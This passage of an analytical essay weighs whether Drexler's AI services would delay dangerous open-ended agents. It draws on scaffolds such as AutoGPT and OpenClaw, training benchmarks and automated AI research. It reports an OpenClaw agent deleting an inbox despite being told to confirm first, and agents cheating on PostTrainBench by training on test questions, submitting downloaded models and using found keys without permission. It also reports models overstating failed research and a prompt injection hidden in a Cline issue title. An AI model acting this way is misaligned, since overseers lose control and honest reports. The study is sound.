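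Dai answered that nobody knew how to use current techniques for a lot of other things either, including many that comprehensive services would need, and asked why this breakthrough should come later than the rest. He had assumed that the services would include long-term strategic planners, as section 27 of the report describes. Shah said he shared Drexler's intuition that long-term planning was more fundamentally hard, but didn't really know why. He suggested that the intuition might come from machine learning being very good at learning tasks but very bad at explicit reasoning. Another possible source was that people tend to build systems out of parts they can understand and predict, which suits services much better than long-term planning. Dai asked whether it was fair to call this an important crux that Drexler had failed to argue for convincingly. Shah agreed, saying the arguments were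 not strong enough for everyone to accept Drexler's position.

Much therefore depends on when the strategic planning service arrives. If it arrives with the other strong services, somebody can assemble Dai's agent almost at once. If it arrives last, people will have the other services for a while before anyone can build the agent, and they can use that time to prepare. Defenders would then have to start preparing without a superhuman strategist of their own. Dai thought it plausible that strategic planning would be among the last services to arrive, though he noted that Drexler doesn't seem to make this argument.

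Developments since 2019 have weakened Shah's argument. He found Drexler's model most convincing on the assumption that a system becomes competent in a domain only through experience in that domain. Language models learn from the writing of people who planned over years, so they can acquire some skill at long-term planning without carrying out a ten-year plan. The length of tasks AI can complete without help has also grown quickly. The evaluator METR measures this length by how long the tasks take skilled people. In 2026, one forecaster at the AI Futures Project estimated that it was doubling about every 4 months, and another estimated about every 4.5 months. Those rates amount to roughly a six- to eightfold increase each year.

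However, METR measures the size of a task, while Shah's argument was about how far into the future a system's aims extend. An agent might complete a month's worth of programming in an afternoon, using tests to check whether the program works. That is only modest evidence that it could run a business through ten years of competitors, lawsuits and market changes, where it would often discover a mistake much too late to correct it.

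### Strong services or weak ones

Richard Ngo does not think services can be both safe enough and useful enough to make agents unattractive. He argues in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) that the more powerful each service is, the harder it is to ensure that it is safe by itself, while weaker services are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

A very strong service would be something like the overseer discussed earlier. If it developed goals of its own, it would already be able to use the other services. Developers could avoid building it by dividing its job among many weaker services. Ngo doubts that they could do this without losing much of its ability, because many complex tasks do not divide neatly. For example, while writing his comments, he had to keep revising an overall impression of Drexler's ideas that he had formed from conversations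 and reading. He could not see how one service could understand the ideas and pass that understanding to another that did the writing.

Ngo accepts that an advanced system may have separate parts. He objects to requiring that people specify, or even be able to understand, what each part does and how the parts communicate. Machine learning had repeatedly done better when training was free to find its own internal structure. He also points out that people use most of the same mental faculties for most of their work. If many services need similar abilities, it may be cheaper to build those abilities once in a single system, particularly if that system can learn new tasks as quickly as people do, without retraining for each one.

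Shah largely shared this expectation. He thought separate, structured services would come first because they need less computing power, and that well-integrated systems would gradually replace them as computing power, data and model capacity grew. But he treated integration and goals as separate matters, and thought it reasonable to predict that even an opaque, integrated system would be specialised for some bounded task and would not search widely for long-term plans. Ngo's efficiency argument is therefore good evidence that developers will merge services, as large general language models have since confirmed, but weaker evidence that the merged systems will have open-ended goals.

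Ngo relies on commercial pressure for that step. If a chief executive can no longer improve on the strategy that one AI system recommends, or on the way another carries it out, the company has little reason to keep the executive and may give the combined system a goal such as maximising shareholder value. Ngo reports that Drexler agrees this would be dangerous, and considers it more relevant than other threats. Shah replied that a company could keep a person in charge without losing much speed, since the AI adviser would do most of the thinking and the person would only need to check that the advice made sense. Ngo thought the AI system would then be running the company, and the person would resemble a board of directors ready to stop it.

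The writer Scott Alexander also expected pressure to build agents. In *Book Review* (2019), his Slate Star Codex post on Drexler's report, he imagines a superintelligent service that has learned from everything people have tried in order to get paperclips. People review the plans it suggests and make paperclips 10 per cent more effectively. A paperclip-making agent would achieve far more, so Alexander inferred that people would eventually want to build one. Gwern Branwen had made a similar argument about AI tools in general. Alexander knew that Drexler disagreed but said he didn't understand why. He also thought that building such an agent would be a very different project from the AI of 2019, and that if ordinary AI could reach superintelligence first, people would have a way to deal with hostile agents later. Drexler hoped for something similar.

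### Where a delay would come from

Ngo expected services to replace people in most intellectually demanding jobs well before anyone built a superhuman unified agent. But he thought such agents would eventually overtake the services, because they would have a more efficient internal structure and would work harder at improving themselves, since greater ability helps with almost any open-ended goal. Services, he argued, improve only as far as people direct them to, and people are cautious and slow. Shah agreed that agents would probably improve themselves faster, but he doubted that the difference was huge, given how little caution developers showed with AI they believed to be safe.

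He answered that a long enough delay would let people use services to build worldwide systems of control, which could restrain any new agent much as governments now restrain most people. The agents might well be better designed than any service, but they would start out in a world that other people already controlled. This is a good answer to the claim about overtaking, provided that the delay happens and people use it to build those systems.

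Ngo considered that unlikely, because it would take both very powerful services and very good cooperation between countries. He added that years of harmless services would make cooperation harder, since people would conclude that the warnings about AI had been wrong. The preparation period might then be long but mostly wasted. Shah put the chance of something like what he had described at perhaps 5 per cent, but said the number was completely made up.

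Ngo also argued that a modest chance of agents being built is enough to make them the main danger. If agents are ten times as dangerous as services, they are the larger threat whenever the chance of somebody eventually building them is above 10 per cent. Shah accepted the arithmetic but not all of Ngo's conclusions. He thought that if services come first, it is reasonable to work on them and then either prevent agents or control them from outside, because methods such as confining an agent or putting it under a strong supervisor are much more likely to work once the services exist.

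A commenter called ryan_b argued under Shah's summary that services could also produce a delay without any agreement between governments. Even if a unified agent would eventually outperform them, money and researchers' time spent on bounded services do not go directly into building an unbounded agent. Shah answered that he believed unified agents were superior, but that this did not mean people should avoid developing services. He found the strategic question hard and had no strong opinion on it.

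This argument concerns *D*, the year in the earlier arithmetic when direct developers would succeed. It depends on services drawing money and people away from those developers, but services also earn money and can attract investors who would otherwise stay out of AI. Suppose, with invented figures, that the world spends $10 billion a year on AI, a fifth of it on building unified agents. If successful services raise the total to $100 billion and the agents' share falls to a twentieth, spending on agents still rises from $2 billion to $5 billion a year. Much of the spending on services also produces things an agent could use, such as better planners and memory.

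Slowing the direct developers also does not affect Dai's client, who buys the services and assembles the agent from them. In the example with one year of remaining work, agents arrive in year 9 whether direct development would have succeeded in year 15, 18 or 40. Diverting effort delays agents only if services leave a great deal of work to do.

### The planning overhang

Shah and Ngo both treated a longer delay as useful if people could get it. Larks (2024) argues in *LLMs as a Planning Overhang*, a forum post of 14 July, that a longer delay could make the first agents more dangerous. The title refers to large language models (LLMs) and alludes to the older idea of a hardware overhang, in which cheap computing power accumulates before anyone has an algorithm that can make full use of it. When the algorithm arrives, it can immediately run on an enormous scale.

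Larks writes that people once expected the first goal-seeking agents to be poor planners. The world could have observed them for a time while they had about as much influence as an ordinary person with little talent for planning. Instead, developers first produced language models that were becoming good at planning and forecasting but mostly had no goals of their own. A later agent can query these models and gain their planning ability at once, even if it can hardly plan by itself.

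Suppose we could score planning ability, with capable people scoring 100 without AI and the first agent scoring 30 on its own. Suppose also that both people and agents can use the best available tool whenever it is better at planning than they are.

| Score of the best planning tool when the first agent appears | Agent with the tool | People with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30 | 100 |
| 60 | 60 | 100 |
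| 120 | 120 | 120 |

In the first row, people meet a weak agent and can learn from its mistakes. In the last row, agents were held back while the tools improved from 20 to 120, so people have no experience of agents, and the first one they meet plans better than any unaided person.

Larks gave a related example when a reader asked for clarification. In it, interpretability research, the study of what happens inside neural networks, makes language models more reliable and takes them from slightly worse than people at planning to slightly better. On the scale in the table, the tool might go from 90 to 110. The agent gains the full 20 points, but people gain only 10, since they could already plan at 100 without it. Larks therefore doubts the value of safety research that makes tools work better unless it also applies to the agents that will one day use them.

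This view suggests a policy nearly opposite to Drexler's. Larks considers restricting agents while promoting tools, but expects people to make agents anyway because machine-learning researchers love making things. Larks then offers, only as a possible conclusion, the alternative of speeding up research on agents as much as possible and slowing down work on planning tools. If agents are coming regardless, it may be better for them to arrive while there are few such tools for them to use.

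The proposal has a serious practical weakness. It treats restricting agents as unrealistic but depends on slowing down planning tools, which are useful to almost everyone and which Larks describes as largely harmless. If developers can't be persuaded to avoid building dangerous agents, they are unlikely to agree to stop improving popular tools. If the slowdown failed, the policy would only have made agents arrive sooner. One commenter made a similar point, writing that nobody can lead the way towards dangerous AI and then expect everyone else to stop when they do. Another doubted that agents were inevitable, arguing that clones are noticeably lacking even though geneticists would presumably enjoy making them.

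The last row of the table also gives a more hopeful reason to prefer delay. There the agent plans no better than people who have the same tool, and those people may have used it for years to find and repair weaknesses in their defences. The agent might still have advantages, such as working faster or not needing a group's agreement before it acts. But a longer wait makes the world safer if defences improve by more than the tools add to the agent's power, and a policy of hurrying agents would leave less time for that improvement.

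Larks's argument also works best if the tools go unused until a capable agent appears, but developers have put each new generation of models into agents soon after its release. People have therefore been able to watch agents become more capable gradually. By 2026 the AI Futures Project was revising its forecasts because agentic coding, in which a model writes and runs programs over many steps, had advanced faster than expected in only a few months. Most coding tasks have an end, though, and an owner who gives one of these agents an open-ended goal will have that year's best planning models available from the first day.

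## How much work it takes to turn services into an agent

The client in Wei Dai's scenario joins a plan maker to a plan executor and connects both to the internet. Doing this in a weekend would leave almost no time to prepare defences, while taking ten years might leave plenty. In 2019 the two sides had little besides intuition to base their estimates on. Engineers have since built many agents out of existing AI services, so we can look at how much work this takes.

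The cost depends on how much the client has to build. Often the client needs only a *scaffold*, which is ordinary software that runs an existing model in a loop and gives it tools and memory. If the model uses tools badly or stops before finishing long tasks, the client can train it further. If no existing model is good enough even with further training, somebody has to develop a new one that matches or beats the best available. Running a scaffold for a day may cost a few dollars in model charges, while developing a new leading model costs well over $100 million.

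### A loop around an existing model

Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *PostTrainBench*, describe how a typical scaffold works. The software sends the model a record of everything so far. If the model's reply contains a request to use a tool, the software runs the tool, adds the result to the record and calls the model again. In pseudocode this takes only a few lines:

```
memory = [goal]
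finished = false
while not finished:
    plan     = model(memory)             # plan the next step
    result   = run_tool(plan.action)     # act, and observe the result
    memory   = memory + [plan, result]   # remember both
    finished = plan.goal_is_met
```

Real scaffolds do more than this. For example, they may require the owner's permission before a risky action, and they compress the memory when it grows too long for the model to read.

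The loop is the same for any goal. With a bounded goal, such as sorting a folder of photographs, the model eventually outputs a completion message and the program stops. The program keeps running if the goal is open-ended, because the model never outputs that message. An owner can therefore turn a bounded assembled agent into an open-ended one by changing the goal in the first line.

AutoGPT was the first program of this kind to become widely known. Toran Bruce Richards, a video-game developer, published it on 30 March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released its model GPT-4. The user typed in a few goals, and the program repeatedly called GPT-4 to choose the next step, search the web and save files. Within about a month, more than 100,000 people had bookmarked it on GitHub, the main website for sharing code. Most of them found it disappointing because it repeated steps, strayed from its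 goals and ran up charges without finishing. Its loop was much the same as the one above, so the weak part was the model.

OpenClaw used the same idea with much better models. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian software developer, released it in November 2025 under the name Clawdbot, and has said that he built the first prototype in about an hour. AI coding tools wrote most of the program, and in January 2026 Steinberger told the newsletter *The Pragmatic Engineer* that he shipped code he did not read. However, he had already spent more than a decade running a software company and knew what to ask the tools for.

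Krebs on Security (2026), a news site about computer crime, describes OpenClaw as a free program that runs on the owner's own computer and acts without waiting for a prompt. It can manage an inbox and calendar, browse the web, run other programs and send messages through apps such as WhatsApp. It spread quickly. One user, Matt Schlicht, told an agent running on OpenClaw to build Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, and said he wrote none of the code himself. In less than a week, Moltbook had more than 1.5 million registered agents, which had posted over 100,000 messages. One owner can register any number of agents, so the number of registrations is a poor measure of how many people were running them.

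Security failures followed almost at once. Summer Yue, a director of safety and alignment at Meta, had told OpenClaw to confirm with her before acting. It began deleting the messages in her inbox anyway, and she had to run to her computer because she could not stop it from her phone. Jamieson O'Reilly, a professional security tester, found hundreds of OpenClaw control pages open to anyone on the internet. An intruder could use them to read months of private messages, copy the owner's passwords and keys, and change what the owner saw. O'Reilly also showed how easily someone could plant a malicious add-on in ClawHub, the public collection of OpenClaw extensions.

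In another case, an attacker used an update to Cline, an AI coding assistant, to install OpenClaw on thousands of machines whose owners had not asked for it. On 28 January 2026, the attacker hid an instruction in the title of a problem report sent to Cline's makers, who used an AI model to sort these reports without properly checking for hostile text. The attacker exploited this and several other weaknesses to get a malicious package into an official update, which installed OpenClaw with full access to the system.

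Most of these failures come from missing precautions, such as a reliable stop button or a way to keep the agent out of the owner's private files. James Wilson of the security programme *Risky Business* said he would not be comfortable running such an agent without first isolating it, but thought many people simply installed it on their laptops. Making an agent controllable is most of the work, so a responsible developer needs much more time than Steinberger's hour, while a client who does not care about control can skip that work.

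Large laboratories also offer the loop ready-made. OpenAI's AgentKit, launched in October 2025, included an editor in which customers could build an agent by connecting boxes on a screen. OpenAI charged no separate fee for it, only the normal price of using its models. Model charges can be very low. Rank and colleagues report that an agent built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 worked on a programming job for nine hours and twenty minutes and used $4.62 in model charges.

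Krebs on Security reports a case that Amazon's cloud division described in February 2026. A Russian-speaking attacker with limited technical ability used several commercial AI services to break into more than 600 firewall devices in at least 55 countries over five weeks. One service wrote the tools and planned the attacks. Another supplied extra plans when the attacker was stuck inside a network, and in one instance the attacker gave it a complete map of a victim's systems and asked for a step-by-step plan to compromise more of them. This is close to Dai's arrangement of planner and executor. The attacker gave up on well-defended networks and moved on to easier ones, so the services made up for a lack of skill only against weak targets.

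### Automating the design of scaffolds

A client who can't design a good scaffold may be able to have one designed automatically. *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (Shengran Hu, Cong Lu and Jeff Clune, 2024) introduced a method called Meta Agent Search. A language model writes a new agent as a computer program, and the system tests it on a set of problems and stores it with its score. The model reads the stored programs before writing the next one, so it can combine ideas that worked. Its best agents outscored the best human-designed ones by 13.6 points on a reading test and 14.4 points on a multilingual test of school mathematics. A complete search cost roughly $300 to $500.

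The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues presented in 2025, is a coding agent that edits its own program. It keeps an archive of earlier versions and can branch off from any of them, because a version that scores poorly may still contain a useful idea. Over 80 rounds, its score on SWE-bench, a set of real software faults to repair, rose from 20 to 50 per cent. A single run took about two weeks and cost around $22,000. The underlying model never changed, so all of the improvement came from the scaffold, the code around the model. But the starting version was deliberately bare, and the final one was only about as good as the best open-source agents written by people, so skilled engineers could have supplied most of the improvements.

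Meta-Harness, published by Yoonho Lee and colleagues in 2026, lets a coding agent search the source code and full working logs of every previous attempt, so it can find out why one failed. ("Harness" is another word for a scaffold.) Earlier systems largely gave the designing model only scores and short summaries. One scaffold found with Meta-Harness raised accuracy on 200 very hard mathematics problems by an average of 4.7 points across five models that were not used in the search. When a scaffold transfers to other models like this, one group can pay for the search and everyone else can copy the result for free.

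These methods improve a program using a test that gives a score in minutes or hours. A client who wants an agent to make as much money as possible over several years has no such test, so the search would have to use a stand-in, such as a simulated business. A scaffold tuned to the simulation might do much worse in real markets.

### Further training of an existing model

A company that develops a language model first trains it to predict enormous amounts of text. The resulting *base model* contains a great deal of knowledge but is bad at following instructions. The company then does *post-training*, which uses examples, feedback and practice problems to turn the base model into a useful assistant. A client who wanted to change a model's abilities or habits would use these same post-training methods.

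PostTrainBench tests whether AI agents can do this job alone. Each agent has ten hours on a single H100, a powerful AI chip, to improve the score of one of four small base models on one of seven tests. The agent has internet access, but Rank and colleagues give it no training data or starting code. It may use any method, but it must not train on the test questions or hand in a different model. Another language model checks for cheating, and a flagged run receives only the base model's original score.

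The benchmark has 28 combinations of model and test. Renting the chip costs at most about $30 for each, or $840 in total. A full run with Claude Opus 4.6, the best agent in March 2026, added about $600 to $750 in model charges. An average attempt therefore cost less than $60, including the chip.

The nine-hour job that cost $4.62 was one of these attempts. The agent had to improve a base model at writing short programs. It found a public set of examples, wrote a filter to remove any that resembled the test, and began training on about 203,000 of them. That was far too many to finish in time, and the run hit a time limit after nearly six hours. The agent cut the number to 20,000, dealt with a missing file and tried again with 30,000. The trained model got 37.3 per cent of the problems right, up from zero in a quick check at the start. A competent engineer would have charged much more, but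 would probably have noticed the problem with the first plan sooner.

In March the best agent scored 23.2 per cent overall, compared with 7.5 for the untrained base models and 51.1 for the versions post-trained by the models' own developers. Scores have since risen quickly. *TrainExplorer* (2026), a November paper by researchers at the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, Alibaba and other institutions, reports 36.2 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in its standard scaffold and 39.0 for GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, in the researchers' own scaffold. OpenAI had already released newer models than GPT-5.6 Sol by then, so these scores may understate what was possible.

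| Test | Base models | Best agent in March 2026 | *TrainExplorer* in November 2026 | Developers' own versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using software tools | 1.5 | 75.9 | 92.0 | 85.0 |
| School mathematics | 20.4 | 41.0 | 78.5 | 87.0 |
| Short programs | 12.8 | 24.7 | 59.0 | 71.5 |
| Graduate-level science | 8.5 | 25.5 | 31.8 | 36.2 |
| Health advice | 9.5 | 18.8 | 30.9 | 43.3 |
| Creative writing | 1.3 | 7.8 | 34.7 | 70.2 |
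| Competition mathematics | 1.7 | 5.0 | 11.4 | 29.2 |
| Weighted average | 7.5 | 23.2 | 39.0 | 51.1 |

The best agent closed 36 per cent of the gap between the base models and the developers' versions in March, and 72 per cent in November. These figures overstate the agents' progress a little, because base models often fail by not answering in the required format. Rank and colleagues found that base models average 18.1 without training if the prompt contains a few worked examples. Measured from that score, the best agent closed 15 per cent of the gap in March and 63 per cent in November.

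The row on software tools matters most for building agents. The test gives the model a request and a description of a function, which the model must call with exactly the right values. A scaffold can do nothing useful with a model that fails at this. Base models almost always fail the test, but AI agents can now train them within ten hours to outscore the versions their developers trained. However, the agents only had to raise one score, while the developers were building general-purpose assistants. The test also uses simple, single calls, so a model that passes can take one step in the loop correctly but may be unable to choose a sensible sequence of a thousand steps.

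A better scaffold also improved the training agents. Rank and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored about 20 in OpenAI's own scaffold but only 7.7 in an open-source one, barely above the untrained models. GLM-4.7, an older Chinese model, produced no improvement in the open-source scaffold. *TrainExplorer* reports that GLM-4.7 scored 33.4 with ANDES, a scaffold that includes a tool for generating training data.

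*TrainExplorer* tries to correct two habits of such agents. They tend to keep adjusting the first method they think of and to change several things at once, so nobody can tell which change helped. The system starts by choosing possible methods from a library of more than 300 research papers. One agent then proposes a change to a single part of the training process, another carries it out, and a third compares the results with the previous version. GLM-5.2 scored 31.7 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding scaffold, and 39.0 in TrainExplorer's. *TrainExplorer* also tests an adaptation of Meta-Harness, which improves the scaffold automatically. It scored 32.9 with the same model, a gain of 1.2 points over Claude Code, compared with 7.3 for the scaffold designed by people. The researchers had more reason to perfect their own system than a rival method, but the difference suggests that human designers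 still have something to add. The chip budget was the same as before, at most $840 for the full set of tests.

Some researchers want to train this skill into the model itself. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes a way to generate many post-training tasks that a computer can run and score. Recordings of agents doing these tasks then become training data for the next model. A client using such a model would need a simpler scaffold and less knowledge of the subject.

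The agents in the March tests also cheated. Some trained on the test questions, and some downloaded a finished model and submitted it as their own. Others found keys to paid AI services and used them without permission to generate training data. A client who orders a trained model from an agent like this might receive one that scores well but does not work. This is a practical obstacle for anyone who cannot check the result, including a client who wants a dangerous agent.

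All this work was on models with one to four billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The strongest models are far larger and need many chips at once, which makes training them more expensive and the engineering harder. It is uncertain how well agents would do the same job at that scale and with a goal less clear than a test score.

### Developing a new leading model

A client who wants an agent more capable than any existing model has a much harder job. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that training GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million. Its successors have used far more computing power. Developing a leading model also takes research, because copying last year's methods produces a model similar to those already available.

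*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a test of that research by Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI. Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to invent a new post-training technique. It used a technique recently published by human researchers, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes, as a comparison. Neither model had seen that paper or had internet access. Each could use 3,000 hours of chip time, which would cost about $7,500 to $9,000 at the rental prices that Rank and colleagues assume.

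On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 per cent of the human technique's improvement. But its method made training much slower, and when Epoch AI compared results after similar amounts of time and counted only legitimate gains, the figure fell to 15 per cent. Even that gain seems to have come from methods Sol already had access to. Fable 5's technique produced no real improvement.

Both models nevertheless wrote up their work as if they had succeeded. They had repeated nearly identical training runs, which eventually produces a good score by chance, and their working notes show that they recognised this would inflate the results. Fable 5's report mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's not at all. A client relying on these reports would have paid for a useless method, so an expert still had to check everything.

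Newer models did not solve the task either, although their training data probably included the human paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the published technique, without saying so. Claude Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild it, but gave up after several experiments went badly. Owen and Bye conclude that carrying out ideas remains a bottleneck, as does coming up with them, because knowing the answer was not enough.

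This is one technique, and human researchers do not reliably match a good recent paper in a few weeks either. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two more cases with a similar outcome. In each, agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer the central question of an unpublished paper. They completed all the engineering without human help, but the papers' authors rejected both results. The post notes that agents have done much better on tasks where a computer can easily verify success.

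Figures from the leading laboratories show what their agents can do with excellent tools and expert users. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. People still set the priorities and decided which results to pursue. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

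On 18 November, OpenAI published a second *Research acceleration* report (2026), subtitled *The jagged frontier*. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents finished an estimated 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour tasks without human help in October, up from 23 per cent in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the figure rose from 13 to 35 per cent. The agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at watching training runs for problems, but only 25 per cent of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. OpenAI warned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they gave the agents, so better agents may not explain all of the rise.

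The chance of success is lower for a whole project than for a single task. Suppose a research project has five tasks, each with a 46 per cent chance of success, and all five must succeed. The chance of completing it without help is 0.46 to the power of 5, or about 2 per cent. If someone can tell when a task has failed and have the agents try it up to three times, with each attempt independent of the others, the chance of success rises to 84 per cent for each task and 42 per cent for the whole project. A reliable check therefore matters a great deal, but the agents in Epoch AI's test made checking difficult by exaggerating their results.

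OpenAI's agents are also expensive to run. In October the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, and someone at the 90th percentile used $23,000. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) adds that researchers complained about the agents' judgement and about "AI slop" (careless machine-made work). They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed. But they said OpenAI's coding agent had helped produce key insights about the main training run for GPT-6.2 Astra, and one researcher had no confidence in keeping an edge over AI in ideas.

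There is also good evidence that this help already matters. The Rundown AI reports Anthropic's estimate that its model Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. "Led" means the model did most of a task from a broad request while a person supervised. METR, which had unusually close access to Anthropic, found that the company's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (range 1.5 to 2.8). METR thought AI assistance probably explained most of the increase, though it had no controlled experiment. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) goes further, arguing that Anthropic has already passed the company's own threshold for dramatic acceleration, roughly a doubling of the pace.

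This is faster progress by organisations that already have expert staff and enormous amounts of computing power. Somebody without either can't yet get a new leading model just by requesting one. The objection's first premise describes services that can build any AI system on request, and current services fall well short of that. But given the rate of improvement in these figures, it would be unwise to count on the shortfall lasting many years.

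### What the objection needs

The objection concerns the work left once very strong services exist. By then the models that provide those services exist too, so a client who wants an agent with the same abilities can put one of them in a loop. The objection therefore does not depend on services being able to develop a leading model. Automated research mainly affects *S*, the year in the earlier arithmetic when the strong services arrive. It would affect *W*, the remaining work, only if a client wanted an agent stronger than every service or wanted Drexler's AGI agent in the strict sense, which has to be able to develop new abilities by its own means. An assembled agent might be dangerous enough without that ability.

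Dai was right that connecting the parts is easy, so *W* is already small in that respect for the assembled agent. Writing the scaffold takes hours or days. Running costs are low, and falling prices and open-weight models reduce them further. It is still uncertain whether connecting excellent services produces an excellent agent.

AutoGPT and OpenClaw suggest that it does, since much the same loop went from a disappointing toy to something people trusted with their inboxes once it ran on better models. But besides improving the models' general ability, the laboratories had trained them to use tools, recover from errors and keep working on long tasks, because customers wanted agents that could finish a programming job. The laboratories had therefore done part of the work of making an agent before they sold the model. In the arithmetic, that work moved from *W* to *S*.

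This weakens Drexler's case for the AI of 2026. He imagined that developers would train each service to deliver one kind of result, so a client building an agent from those services would have had to add persistence and tool use separately. Today's models come with both. If a skill is still missing, PostTrainBench gives some reason to think that further training could add it cheaply, at least when the skill has a clear test.

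Agents that persist at a programming job aren't necessarily competent at open-ended goals, where nobody has given them a test to pass. Shah expected long-term planning to be especially hard, and the results on open-ended research are modest evidence that he was right. The agents that worked on the unpublished papers completed the engineering but did not produce research that the original authors would accept. The agents in Epoch AI's test neither found a useful new technique nor reported their failure accurately. These are weaknesses in the services as much as in the agents, since a strategic planning service with the same faults would not be very strong.

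A study could settle the matter by comparing two uses of each model in a sequence of new models. In the first, capable people run a small business with the model as an adviser whose proposals they approve or reject. In the second, a small team has a month and $10,000 to turn the same model into an agent, using public tools and any further training it can afford. The agent then runs a similar business for a year without help, under legal and financial limits that keep its mistakes from hurting anyone. The researchers would record when the advised businesses first did as well as good human managers, and how much later the cheap agents did.

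If the agents caught up within a few months, *W* would be close to zero, and the objection would be right that the remaining step takes little work. A lag of five years or more, despite serious attempts to close it, would mean that long-term autonomy is a separate achievement and would give Drexler the interval his plan needs. The test would have to include the strongest models available, because a lag among weak ones could mean only that the services were not yet good enough.

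## Whether people still ask for agents when services can do the work

If a client can turn strong services into an agent within days, how soon a dangerous agent appears depends largely on how soon someone asks for one. Drexler expects few requests, because a buyer who can already get a cure or a finished design from services gains nothing by also ordering an agent. The main counterargument was already circulating when his report appeared.

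### Why buyers remove the person

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by Gwern Branwen, responds to a 2011 proposal by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Karnofsky thought that very powerful AI could work as a tool, and that it would be extraordinarily useful and much safer than an agent. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, leaving the driver free to ignore it. An agent would do the same calculation and then carry out the answer itself.

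Branwen replies that people want the result rather than the advice, just as someone who asks for directions wants to arrive. Branwen also argues that as AI improves, waiting for a person to read the advice and act on it takes up a larger share of the total time. This argument relies on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, under which speeding up one part of a process helps less and less as the other parts take up most of the time. Suppose an AI system needs nine hours for a job and a person then needs an hour to check the result.

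| Time the AI system takes | Total time with the check | Speed gained by dropping the check |
|---|---|---|
| 9 hours | 10 hours | 1.1 times |
| 54 minutes | 1 hour 54 minutes | 2.1 times |
| 5.4 minutes | 1 hour 5 minutes | 12 times |

In the first row, few businesses would give up a safety check to save a tenth of the time. In the last row, a business that drops the check works twelve times as fast as a competitor that keeps it. The competitor could run many jobs in parallel to avoid waiting, but a person who spends an hour on each check can still approve only about eight jobs a day. Branwen accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow the change, but expects the pressure to drop checks to remain.

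He also thinks people eventually become bad at checking. In "advanced chess", a person and a chess program play as a team. At first grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch their blunders. Later the players mostly picked between moves the program suggested. From about 2007, teams increasingly lost because of the person's mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. Peter McCluskey, who had taken part in the 2019 discussion of Drexler's report, found some hope in the same history because the partnership worked well for about a decade, and a similar decade with strong AI services would give people useful time to prepare.

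Branwen's commercial argument explains why buyers would remove approvals, but not why they would want tasks with no endpoint. A machine translator with no proofreader is faster and riskier, but it still stops at the last page. The argument is therefore a reason to expect plenty of agents in Drexler's loose sense, without showing that they will have open-ended goals. Branwen comes closer to showing demand for such goals with stock trading, where he says people would rather have a machine that produces money than excellent advice about what to buy.

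### Whether agency makes a system more intelligent

Branwen's second argument is that agents will also think better, because being able to act lets a system choose what to learn from. Statisticians know this effect from medical trials. A conventional trial might recruit 1,000 patients before anyone looks at the results, while a sequential trial, in which researchers check the results as they come in, can often stop after a fraction of that number. Similarly, an AI system could choose its training examples, its next experiment, when to look something up and how long to work on a hard question.

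Branwen also gives what he calls a trivial proof that the best agent should never be worse than the best tool, since an agent can always decline to act and do what a tool does. He notes that this assumes the agent has enough data to learn when acting is unhelpful. The proof also compares only performance, and a buyer has to pay for supervision and accidents too.

Most of the choices on Branwen's list happen during training or inside a computation, so a system can make them without pursuing any goal in the outside world. The agents in PostTrainBench had a lot of freedom to choose their own data and experiments, but the job was bounded, and they handed over a trained model after ten hours. In Drexler's model, a separate development process improves each service, and McCluskey similarly sees little pressure to let AI make the most far-reaching decisions in that process.

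The computer scientist Boaz Barak disagrees with Branwen about where the intelligence comes from. His blog post *GPT as an “Intelligence Forklift”* (Windows on Theory, 2023) compares language models to a forklift that does the heavy lifting for its operator. Asked about Branwen's essay, Barak replied that prediction on a fixed body of text is the most efficient way to turn computing power into intelligence. A model can make trillions of predictions during training, but it could not take trillions of actions and wait each time for the world to respond. He did not doubt that people would build agents or that agents would be useful, and he was not arguing for a person in every loop.

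Barak estimated that prediction used 99.9 per cent of the computation behind GPT-3.5-generation chatbots. A light "adapter" then made the predictor useful in conversation. He thought a stock-trading agent built on GPT-4 would have the same structure, with a very large predictor and some thin layers on top. The 99.9 per cent figure is probably too high for 2026 models, which laboratories have also trained to use tools and keep working on long tasks.

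This is a good answer to Branwen's second argument, because it means developers can get most of the intelligence without building an agent. But it doesn't help Drexler much with the client who wants an agent anyway, because a thin agent layer is easy to add.

### How much freedom an owner would give

McCluskey tries to work out how tempting open-ended agents would be by looking at companies. Companies are already slightly superhuman because they have expertise in more fields than any one person. He imagines founding a pizza company. As its only employee, he makes every decision. With a few hundred employees, he can still control policy closely, but this takes most of his attention. With thousands, he has to give people a general idea of how to balance tasty food against healthy food and let them work out the details. He would still let them spend only a few per cent of the company's resources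 on long-term development.

To expand further, he would stop managing and invest in many companies instead. Investors largely reward companies for maximising future profits, discounted for the wait, and McCluskey says he doesn't try very hard to predict how much a company will spend on research. Investing this way is close to giving a company an open-ended goal. He reached that point because he ran out of attention, not because he wanted his companies to be autonomous, and an owner of many AI systems would have the same problem.

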